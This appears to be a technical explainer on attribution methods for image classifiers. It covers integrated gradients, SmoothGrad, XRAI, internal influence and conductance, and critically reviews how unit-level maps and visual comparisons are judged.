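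A network may use a feature that doctors consider irrelevant. One clipped picture highlighted a notch at the edge of the retinal photograph, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that some makes of camera may have been used more often for patients with certain grades of the disease, so the network learned to use the notch. The doctors' preferences are therefore evidence that a picture is plausible, but not that it faithfully shows which features the network used.

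### Why the photograph shows through

The ImageNet examples in the 2017 paper show each photograph with its pixels multiplied by their scores, so pixels with high scores stay visible and the rest go dark. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes the scores as a "(soft) window" over the image.

With a black baseline, this recipe multiplies by the photograph twice. Integrated gradients has already multiplied a pixel's average gradient $\bar g$ by its brightness $x$, and the drawing step multiplies by $x$ again. For a grey pixel, the brightness in the finished picture is therefore proportional to

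$$x \times |x\,\bar g| = x^2\,|\bar g|$$

If two pixels have brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.3 but the same average gradient, the network's output is equally sensitive to both. Their scores still differ by a factor of 3, and their brightnesses in the picture differ by a factor of 9.

The same arithmetic makes high-contrast edges stand out. Brightness changes sharply at an edge, so the product tends to change sharply there too, even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model that has random weights $w_i$. A map of its gradient is random noise, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline gives $w_i x_i$, a noisy copy of the photograph.

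Sundararajan and Taly measured the size of this effect on images of digits. They multiplied each image by random numbers and ranked the non-black pixels by the absolute value of the result. Two such rankings had an average correlation of 0.42, although they had only the image in common. When they kept the signs and compared the scores from a trained network with those from a randomised one, the correlation fell to zero. The scores depended on what the network had learned, but taking absolute values hid much of that dependence.

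Viewers can easily miss the difference. In a photograph of a junco, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in the integrated-gradients map after they had randomised several blocks of the network's layers, even though the signs of the attribution scores had changed almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Edges can also appear without multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter followed by ReLU and a sum. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even the plain gradient traces edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

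Multiplying by the image once makes sense because, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the output of a linear model. The second multiplication lacks this justification because it changes only the display.

A heat map over a grey copy of the photograph avoids the second multiplication, but it partly covers the photograph, and viewers can mistake edges in the photograph for edges in the map. The 2019 paper's alternative is to draw outlines. Software removes stray specks, groups the remaining pixels into connected patches, keeps those with the largest total attribution and draws their borders. The ophthalmologists preferred outlines to clipped heat maps by about two to one across 51 images, even though the outlines missed important features more often.

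### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, reduces speckle before anyone draws the map. The user adds random noise to a photograph many times, computes an attribution map $M$ for each copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The inputs are the photograph, an attribution method, the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies $n$. The output is a map the same size as before. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the image's brightness range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 steps of integrated gradients per copy, 50 copies require 2,500 gradient calculations for one picture.

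They average because gradients in these networks fluctuate sharply. They gradually changed a photograph's pixel values in a random direction, by so little that the first and last images looked identical and the network labelled every image along the way correctly. The gradient for a single pixel still changed greatly. If such changes are meaningless, the average gradient over nearby images is more informative than the gradient for one image.

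However, the average describes the network's behaviour on noisy copies of the photograph, not on the photograph alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the result slightly less precise as a local attribution. With integrated gradients and a fixed baseline, the smoothed scores add up to the average output over the noisy copies minus the output for the baseline, which can differ from the total for the photograph itself. The averaging must also come before any absolute values are taken, because scores of +9 and −9 from two copies cancel only if they keep their signs.

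It is still unclear whether SmoothGrad removes errors or real information. Smilkov and colleagues judged its maps by eye on 200 images and found them more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients, but acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad with noise of 5 to 20 percent and about 50 copies, says the question remains unresolved.

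### Pooling scores over regions

XRAI goes further and replaces scattered pixels with whole regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, start with integrated gradients and add together the scores from a black baseline and a white one, so that neither dark nor bright pixels lose credit. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour. Do this six times, from fine to coarse, and discard segments smaller than 20 pixels.
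2. Expand each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes the edges around it.
3. Find the segment whose uncovered part has the highest attribution per pixel, and add it to the selected area.
4. Repeat until the selected area fills the image or no segments remain.

If $M$ is the area selected so far and $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, the third step picks the segment $s$ with the highest

$$g_s = \frac{1}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

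where $s \setminus M$ is the part of $s$ outside $M$. The result is a ranking of regions, from which the user can display, say, the top 5 percent of the image.

Pooling scores over a region lets noise in the individual pixels cancel. In the eight-pixel example, if the wheel and the road were each one segment, XRAI would choose the wheel first because its pixels average 31 and the road's average 0. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Kapishnikov and colleagues found both positive and negative pixel scores for "cat", but the total was positive inside a box around the cat and negative inside a box around the dog.

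XRAI loses detail inside a segment. If a network relied only on the bolts of a wheel, XRAI might still highlight the whole wheel. A faint texture that crosses several segments would lose its shape, and a segment whose positive and negative evidence cancelled out would rank low even if both mattered.

Pooling also improved results in two tests. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, pixel scores from the black and white baselines reached 0.729 on a localisation measure with a maximum of 1, while XRAI's pooled scores reached 0.836 with the same network and attribution method. Because segments follow visible boundaries, part of this gain may come from the segmentation rather than from better information about the network. The second test uses no human markings. It reveals the highlighted parts of a blurred photograph to the network. On the Inception network, XRAI scored 0.720, against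 0.601 for the unpooled scores.

### What a fair visual comparison holds fixed

Recent papers still follow very different protocols. Yosovich, Sdobnov and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Orbital Angular Momentum in Turbid Tissue-like Scattering Medium*, explained a convolutional network that classifies twisted laser beams. They used integrated gradients with a black baseline and 50 steps, then drew the maps as follows:

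- They took the absolute value of each score, separately for each input channel.
- They replaced each value $v$ with $\log(1+v)$, clipped the results at the 99th percentile and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.
- They applied the Inferno colour scheme and laid the heat map over the image at an opacity of 0.65.

The logarithm reduces the ratios between large scores but leaves scores far below 1 almost unchanged. For example, a score of 100 is ten times a score of 10 before the logarithm and about 1.9 times afterwards. These images have more than two million pixels, so individual scores are probably tiny and the logarithm may have had little effect.

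Ma, Stathaki and Lazarou (2025), in *No Masks Needed*, wanted a solid region instead of a heat map. They worked with medical images and a vision transformer, which is not convolutional. They averaged integrated gradients over five noisy copies, converted the map to greyscale, spread out its contrast and kept the pixels above a threshold. They then joined nearby fragments, trimmed the borders and filled small holes.

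They also tried a different final stage, which cuts the map into two groups of similar pixels. On mammograms, this raised the overlap with regions marked by experts from 34.3 to 43.7 percent. On images of polyps in the bowel, it lowered the overlap from 44.6 to 41.4 percent. The attribution method stayed the same, so the better final stage depended on the images.

A fair visual comparison of two attribution methods therefore uses the same network, photograph and output, and the same rules for combining colours, treating signs, clipping and scaling. Any smoothing or pooling has to apply to both methods. This is possible even with XRAI, since *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) shows that other attribution methods can replace integrated gradients in XRAI's procedure. Software defaults also need checking, because one TruLens display,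 according to the library's *Visualization Methods*, blurs the scores, keeps only positive ones and dims the rest of the image unless the user changes the settings.

Random choices also need to be controlled, because Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that a new random seed alone can change an explanation, and that this change does not show up in average accuracy over a dataset. A few attractive examples are therefore weak evidence, and *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a way to inspect maps systematically across complete datasets.

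Showing the same number of pixels from each map is sensible but does not make the maps fully comparable. A thousand pixels can show the shape of an entire car if they are scattered, but may cover only one wheel if they are adjacent. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that a few pixels along edges can also reveal more than the same number in a smooth area. A picture of what drives one hidden unit has a further advantage in looking focused, because it is confined to the unit's receptive field. A comparison with integrated gradients should therefore use several thresholds and include the integrated-gradients scores within that receptive field.

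## How the importance of an internal unit is measured

An internal-unit explanation shows only what drives the few units an analyst has picked, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst ranks the units. In conv4_1 of VGG16, choosing the top two leaves out more than 401,000 others. A bad ranking can still produce crisp pictures of regions that hardly affected the label.

### Why activation is a poor guide

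The simplest approach is to rank units by activation. An activation measures how strongly the image drives a unit, but the unit's effect on the label also depends on later layers. For example, a unit that detects leaves may be very active on the trees behind a car but have almost no effect on the "sports car" logit. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to separate these properties. A unit's receptive field describes its response to the image, and its projective field describes its effect on the output.

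A unit's activation also doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the logit. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, but later layers can multiply its activation by a negative weight. The logit then falls as the unit becomes more active.

An invented network with two pixels, three hidden units and one output $F$ shows how misleading activations can be:

$$A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad B = x_2 - x_1, \qquad C = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad F = 2A + 5B - C$$

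For an image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the activations of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 3, 1 and 4, and the output is 7. Unit $C$ is the most active and is the only one that lowers the output. Unit $B$ is the least active, but the output is most sensitive to it.

The mismatch also appears in real networks. Melander and colleagues studied ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They calculated how much each channel contributed to the top logit by extending integrated gradients to hidden layers. At every layer they examined, fewer channels had large contributions than had high activations.

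### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues rank units by internal influence, the average gradient of an output with respect to a unit. To calculate it, an analyst makes three choices:

- **The slice** is the layer at which to cut the network in two. The first part, $h$, turns an image $x$ into the activations $z = h(x)$, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into the output.
- **The quantity of interest** is the number to explain. It can be the score for one class or the difference between the scores for two classes.
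- **The distribution of interest**, $P$, is the set of images to average over, with a weight for each.

The influence of unit $j$ on the quantity of interest $f$ is then

$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}$ stands for the average over images drawn from $P$. With $N$ equally weighted photographs, this is just the sum of $N$ gradients divided by $N$. In the invented network the influences of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 2, 5 and −1, so unit $B$ ranks first.

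Using a difference of scores changes which units rank as most important. If making a wheel unit more active raises the "sports car" and "convertible" scores equally, the unit has no influence on the difference between them. This is why the comparison with "convertible" could highlight the hard roof.

Internal influence depends just as much on the choice of images. For a single photograph, it is the plain gradient. Averaged over all photographs of sports cars, it identifies units that matter to the class in general. An analyst can also average over the images on the straight path from a baseline to a photograph, which comes close to integrated gradients but omits the multiplication by the change in the input. Captum implements this last version under the name "internal influence".

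Leino and colleagues proved that the average gradient is the only measure that satisfies their axioms. Three of these concern the inputs:

- **Linear agreement:** in a linear model, an input's influence equals its coefficient.
- **Distributional marginality:** if two models have the same gradient with respect to an input on all the chosen images, that input has the same influence in both.
- **Distribution linearity:** the influence over a mixture of image sets is the same mixture of the separate influences.

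Two conditions, slice invariance and preprocessing, extend the measure to hidden units. Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence not depend on how the rest of the network is cut, provided the unit and its effect on the output stay the same. Under preprocessing, a hidden unit that perfectly predicts an input has the influence the input would have had.

This proof depends heavily on the linear agreement axiom, which sets the importance of $A$ in $2A$ at 2, whether the activation of $A$ is 3 or 0.003. Someone who thinks importance should also reflect the activation would reject this axiom, and could not use the proof to choose another measure.

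The best evidence that internal influence outperforms activation comes from a test on five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Leino and colleagues ranked the 4,096 units in VGG16's first fully connected layer by their influence on one class, averaged over images of that class. They kept some of the units with the strongest positive influence and some with the strongest negative, and set the rest to zero. They then used the reduced network only to decide whether an image belonged to the class, and called it an "expert" if it found more of the class's images than the full network did, with comparable precision.

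For comparison, they also built reduced networks from the units with the highest average activations. The table gives each network's recall, the share of the class's images that it recognised.

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
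| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so none of the networks wrongly assigned an image to the class. The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1 percent were enough to match the full network. Networks built from the most active units needed at least half of the layer to match the full network. With about 1 percent of the units, they recognised no images of the class.

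Removing units can improve recall, probably because many of the removed units supported competing classes. Influence has a sign, so it can separate these units from helpful ones, which may account for part of its advantage over activation. The test doesn't directly measure location, because every unit in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole image.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed an alternative measure called conductance. It measures how much of each pixel's integrated-gradients score passes through a given hidden unit.

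The calculation relies on the chain rule. A pixel $x_i$ affects the output through all the units $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of a hidden layer, so its gradient is a sum with one term for each unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_1} + \frac{\partial y_2}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_2} + \cdots$$

Keeping only the term for one unit $y$ in the integrated-gradients formula gives the part of the pixel's score that passes through $y$. Adding up these parts over all pixels gives the unit's total conductance:

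$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The next table does this for the invented network, with a baseline of zero.

| | Through A | Through B | Through C | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Pixel 2 | 4 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| Conductance | 6 | 5 | −4 | 7 |

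Each row adds up to a pixel's integrated-gradients score, and each column adds up to a unit's conductance. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the change in the output, so conductance, like integrated gradients, satisfies completeness. A channel's conductance is the sum of its units' conductances. In this example, $C$ ranks first by activation, $B$ by influence and $A$ by conductance.

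Conductance was slow to compute in its original form. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a much simpler formula. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes along the path. Multiplying it by $\partial y/\partial x_i$ and adding up over all pixels therefore gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes:

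$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\,\Big(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

Here $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ are evenly spaced images from the baseline to the photograph. At each step, the software multiplies the gradient at the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step. Conductance is thus integrated gradients computed at the hidden layer, along the path the activations follow as the image changes.

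That path is usually not straight. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that an activation may rise and then fall on the way to its final value. Melander and colleagues describe an alternative that follows a straight line from the layer's activations for the baseline to its activations for the photograph. Both versions are complete, but they can divide the credit differently among the units.

Suppose one input $x$ rises from 0 to 2 and feeds two hidden units, $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = \max(x - 1,\, 0)$, and the output is $\min(y_1 + y_2,\, 1)$. The output reaches its maximum of 1 before $y_2$ starts to respond, so conductance gives $y_1$ a score of 1 and $y_2$ a score of 0. If the activations instead move in a straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, the scores are two thirds and one third. But that line passes through combinations such as $(0.4,\, 0.2)$, which no input can produce.

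### Sensitivity or a share of the output

Dhamdhere and colleagues argued that internal influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, the first part of a network is $f(x) = -x$ and the second is $g(y) = y$. When $x$ rises from a baseline of 0 to 1, the hidden value $y$ and the output both fall from 0 to −1. The gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is +1 everywhere, so the influence of $y$ is +1. Its conductance is −1, which matches the change in the output. Because $y$ is the only unit in its layer, they considered an influence of +1 highly undesirable.

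Leino and colleagues replied that attribution measures how much of the output can be credited to a unit, whereas influence measures how sensitive the output is to that unit. Raising $y$ would raise the output, so +1 is correct as a measure of sensitivity.

They also saw no reason why sensitivities should add up to the change in the output. Even measures of how power is shared among voters do not always satisfy completeness. They cite Philip Straffin's analysis of two such measures, only one of which is complete. The analysis showed that the better choice depends on how independently the voters act.

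This reply answers the example, but sensitivity may still be the wrong thing to measure when locating the features behind a prediction. A unit that outputs zero for a photograph can have a large influence if activating it would greatly change the network's output, even though the network did not use that unit's feature as positive evidence in that photograph. A unit's share of the output seems closer to what "used by the network in its prediction" means, at least for a single image.

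A weakness of conductance is that it depends on a baseline and on the artificial images along the path. Leino and colleagues raised this objection to integrated gradients, whose axioms do not require an explanation to rely only on realistic images. They suspected that attribution and influence would be useful for different purposes.

Multiplying the gradient at the photograph by the unit's activation is a compromise that takes little computation, but it can overstate the unit's importance. Suppose the output is $\max(y - 1,\, 0)$, where $y$ is the unit's activation. If $y$ rises from 0 to 1.1, the output rises by only 0.1. Gradient times activation gives $y$ a score of 1.1, while its conductance is 0.1.

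### What happens when channels are removed

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measures on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they took the ten channels with the highest conductance and switched them off one at a time, by setting the channel's bias to minus infinity so that ReLU always returned zero. They recorded how far the logit of the predicted class dropped and correlated these drops with the conductances. They repeated the procedure for the other measures.

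They also ran the test on a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the correlations for both networks.

| Measure | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this test favours gradient times activation. Switching off a unit moves its activation from $y$ to 0, and for a small change the effect on the output is approximately

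$$F(y) - F(0) \approx y\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}$$

The right-hand side is gradient times activation, so its high correlation is unsurprising. The test also puts internal influence at a disadvantage because influence leaves out the factor $y$. If the test had instead raised every activation by the same tiny amount, the plain gradient would have predicted the effects almost perfectly. The correlations therefore show which measure best predicts the effect of removal, but not whether importance should mean sensitivity or a share of the output.

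The negative correlation in the review classifier shows how much the missing factors can matter. Conductance multiplies by the change in the input, which in this network is a list of numbers for each word. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the reversed sign to most of these numbers being negative.

Another test was to count how many channels had to be removed before GoogLeNet changed its label. When the channels with the highest conductance were removed first, the average was 3.7 out of 5,484. Only three images needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten channels with the highest influence changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images.

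This is a serious failure for anyone using influence to explain single photographs, but it does not contradict the results for experts. Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged gradients along the path from a baseline to each photograph, whereas Leino and colleagues averaged over real images of a class. The experts also came from one fully connected layer, while GoogLeNet's channels came from nine layers. Activations and gradients can differ greatly in size between layers, which would make a ranking by gradients alone less reliable.

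Dhamdhere and colleagues separately tested whether the top channels could be used to tell classes apart. They chose four groups of five ImageNet classes, such as five breeds of dog. For each measure, they selected the channels that scored highest on 30 training images per class and trained a simple linear classifier on only those channels. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy on 20 other images per class.

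| Measure | 5 channels | 10 channels | 15 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Conductance did best at every size, though its lead over gradient times activation shrank from 12 points with five channels to about 3 points with twenty. Unlike the removal test, this test is not biased towards gradient times activation. But it gives less direct evidence of which channels GoogLeNet uses, because a channel can help a new classifier distinguish two breeds even if GoogLeNet's later layers largely ignore it.

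Shrikumar and colleagues found that conductance predicted changes in the output no better than a single gradient in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 10 percent of units whose activations differed most from those for a black image, reset them to the black-image values, and compared the actual change in the output with the change each measure predicted. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation. DeepLIFT, an older method, had an error of 145.7 and took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with ten steps.

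In a much deeper classifier, ResNet-152, Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the units of a layer by their average conductance and set them to zero in that order. In an early convolutional layer, removing the top-ranked units first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, and removing the lowest-ranked first did less damage than removing units at random. In a fully connected layer near the output, the order hardly mattered. They suggest that importance is spread evenly across that layer because it is used for all 1,000 classes. A ranking for a single class can still be informative there. When they ranked units by their conductance for lemons, removing the top ones quickly reduced accuracy on lemons in both layers.

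### Single units or learned directions

All of these measures score individual units or channels, which may not make sense if one channel responds to several unrelated patterns, such as car wheels and dog noses. Many researchers think this happens because networks represent more patterns than they have channels, an idea known as superposition. Each pattern would then correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels. Researchers try to recover these directions from a large collection of activations using a technique called dictionary learning.

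Internal influence extends easily to directions. If a direction $d$ has weight $d_k$ on channel $k$, moving the activations at one position along $d$ changes the output at the rate

$$\sum_k d_k\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}$$

Averaging this over the chosen images gives the direction's influence. It is harder to determine whether learned directions describe the network better than its own channels do.

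*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports that people find learned directions easier to recognise than individual channels. The directions came from a method that splits activations into combinations of non-negative parts, and each was the counterpart of a particular channel. The experiments used ResNet-50 and VGG16 and had 481 participants. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or a direction, next to nine that did not, and then chose which of two new images matched the first group. Guessing would be right half the time.

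Participants could sometimes guess correctly from the kind of object alone, for example if one group of images showed monkeys and the other did not. After Colin and colleagues matched the object categories of the two groups, accuracy was 85.1 percent for directions and 76.2 percent for channels on ResNet-50, and 81.5 and 77.1 percent on VGG16. The advantage of directions grew in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues thought the matching had only partly removed the shortcut.

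Colin and colleagues compared the importance of each direction to the network with that of its matching channel by multiplying gradients by values. They found no significant difference in ResNet-50 and only a small advantage for directions in VGG16. Their results therefore support directions mainly for naming what a network responds to. A channel that responds to both wheels and noses is hard to name, but a picture of what activates it in one photograph of a car can still mark the wheel.

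It is less clear whether the directions found by sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each set of activations from a few learned directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the evidence as inconclusive. They had a language model describe what activated each direction, then tested how well a model could predict the activations on other images from that description. The prediction scores did not correlate with the standard measures of interpretability, which also did not correlate with one another. The study used vision transformers, so its findings may not apply to VGG16.

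Learned directions also depend on the training run that produced them, whereas a trained network's channels are fixed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which also studied vision transformers, Li (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed. Li matched each direction with its closest counterpart from another run, removed the two separately and compared the effects on the network's output. The effects counted as equivalent if they differed by at most half the size of the effect of removing the first direction. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs were equivalent, depending on the network, layer and autoencoder size, and none were equivalent when Li shuffled the pairs.

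Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions of channels in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, instead of on their activations. The autoencoder identified groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute to the output together. Modes corresponded more closely to ImageNet classes than single channels did, although the autoencoder was trained without class labels. Removing the top 2 percent of channels in the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

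Disabling a class took fewer removals with modes built from contributions than with modes built from activations. This supports the case against ranking by activation but does not show that groups are better than single channels, because Melander and colleagues did not run the same removal test on single channels ranked by contribution. Their results were nearly identical across random seeds when they summed all the modes linked to a class. Individual modes could still vary, since two runs might divide the same channels into different groups.

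## How internal units are traced back to image regions, and the 2018 comparison

Because ranking a layer's units does not show where in the photograph the evidence lies, the analyst runs a second attribution that explains one unit's activation instead of the class score. This produces a map of the pixels that drive the unit.

### From a unit to pixels

Any attribution method can do this second step. With integrated gradients, pixel value $i$ gets the following score for a unit whose activation is $z$:

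$$\mathrm{IG}^{z}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the unit's activation for the photograph minus its activation for the baseline. The calculation does not use the layers after the unit, so the class affects which unit the analyst picks but not that unit's map.

This can mislead, as the invented network from the previous section shows. Its hidden units are $A = x_1 + x_2$, $B = x_2 - x_1$ and $C = 2x_1 + x_2$, and its output is $F = 2A + 5B - C$. For the image $(1, 2)$ and a baseline of zero, the maps of the three activations are:

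| | Map of A | Map of B | Map of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both pixels drive $C$ strongly, so a viewer might take its map as evidence for the output. But $C$ lowers the output.

Conductance avoids this by keeping the class score in the calculation. Dhamdhere and colleagues also use it pixel by pixel, before adding up a unit's scores:

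$$\mathrm{Cond}^{z}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the invented network, $\partial F/\partial z$ is −1 for $C$, so $C$'s conductance map is its activation map with the signs reversed. In a deep network, $\partial F/\partial z$ changes along the path, so a unit's two maps can differ in shape as well as sign.

A map of what activated a concept may often have nearly the same shape as a map of what that concept contributed to a logit. *FaCT* (2025) compares the two by eye and reports no distinguishable difference, in networks where each logit is an exact weighted sum of concept activations, with weights that depend on the image. An explanation still needs to report whether a unit raised or lowered the score.

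### The patch behind one unit

In conv4_1 of VGG16, the layer in the sports car example, a unit's map can't extend beyond a receptive field 60 pixels wide. The table shows how this width builds up. Each layer adds one less than its window width, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs, which doubles after every pooling layer.

| Layer | Window | Distance between inputs | Added width | Receptive field |
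|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| conv1_2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| pool1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| conv2_1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| conv2_2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| pool2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| conv3_1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| conv3_2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| conv3_3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| pool3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| conv4_1 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 60 |

The full patch covers about 7 percent of the photograph. Units at the border cover less because part of their patch falls outside the image, and a corner unit covers only 34 by 34 pixels.

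A channel in conv4_1 has 784 units, one for each position on a 28 by 28 grid. The patches of neighbouring units lie 8 pixels apart, and together the patches cover the entire image. A map of the whole channel can therefore highlight anything the filter responds to, such as wheels at both ends of a car, while a map of one unit can show only what lies in that unit's patch.

### How unit maps add up to the full map

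Pixel-level conductance also shows exactly how a unit's map relates to an ordinary integrated-gradients map. Putting the chain rule's sum over the units $z_1, z_2, \dots$ of a layer into the formula for integrated gradients, and moving it outside the integral, gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{z_j}_i(x)$$

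The integrated-gradients map is thus the sum of the conductance maps of all the units in any layer that the whole signal passes through. For conv4_1, the sum includes 401,408 maps, one per unit. A pixel well inside the image lies in the receptive fields of 25,000 to 33,000 of these units, and its score is the sum of its conductances through them.

One unit's map can look more focused than the full map without being more accurate. Suppose a network has four units, each driven by a different quarter of the photograph and each contributing equally to the output. The full map is the sum of the four units' maps, so its attribution is spread evenly over the four quarters. The map of the unit that responds to the wheel has all its attribution in the wheel's quarter. If we scored each map by the share of its attribution inside that quarter, the unit's map would score 100 percent and the full map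 25 percent, even though the full map correctly reflects the network's use of all four quarters.

Separating the terms shows individual contributions that are lost in the sum. In the invented network, pixel 1 raises the output through $A$ and lowers it through $B$ and $C$, but the full map shows only the total of −5. If the contributions had cancelled, the full map would have left the pixel blank.

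Unit maps can also show what kind of feature a region supplied. Dhamdhere and colleagues drew conductance maps for channels in GoogLeNet and found one that picked out glare and another that picked out red areas, each in photographs with different labels. A full map might mark the same shiny patch, but it wouldn't show whether the network had used the glare or the object underneath. The researchers selected these examples and interpreted them by eye.

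### The sports car comparison

The claim that internal units localise better is based on one figure, in which Leino and colleagues compare three kinds of explanation for a photograph that VGG16 labelled "sports car".

One explanation in the 2018 comparison was a map of input influence, computed directly on the pixels. For the next, the researchers ranked the units of conv4_1 by their influence on the probability of "sports car" and picked the top two. They measured the influence of the pixels on each of these units, separately for each colour, and scaled the photograph's pixels by the result. This produced a picture for each unit, one showing the wheel and the other the side of the car.

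The third kind concerned why the network chose "sports car" over "convertible". Leino and colleagues ranked the units by their influence on the difference between the two classes' probabilities, and the top unit's region contained the car's hard roof.

For the pixel map in this comparison, Leino and colleagues set their measure "to match saliency maps", an older method than integrated gradients that takes the plain gradient of the class score at the photograph itself. Plain gradients suffer from the saturation and noise that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were designed to reduce, so the comparison can't show that internal units localise better than integrated gradients. It also changed several things at once, since the unit pictures explained a different output, at a different depth, over a much smaller area.

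Leino and colleagues attributed the distinct regions in the unit pictures to the limited receptive field, but any unit in the layer would show a distinct region for the same reason. Even the least influential unit in conv4_1 would have produced a picture at most 60 pixels wide, and if its patch had fallen on a headlight, the picture might have looked just as convincing. The comparison did not include pictures from uninfluential units as a control.

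The 2018 comparison rests on a judgement by eye about one photograph. It included no localisation score and did not test whether the network's output depended more on the wheel and the side than on the pixels that the direct map marked. Such a test could have compared the drop in the "sports car" score after covering the two regions with the drop after covering an equal number of the top pixels from an integrated-gradients map.

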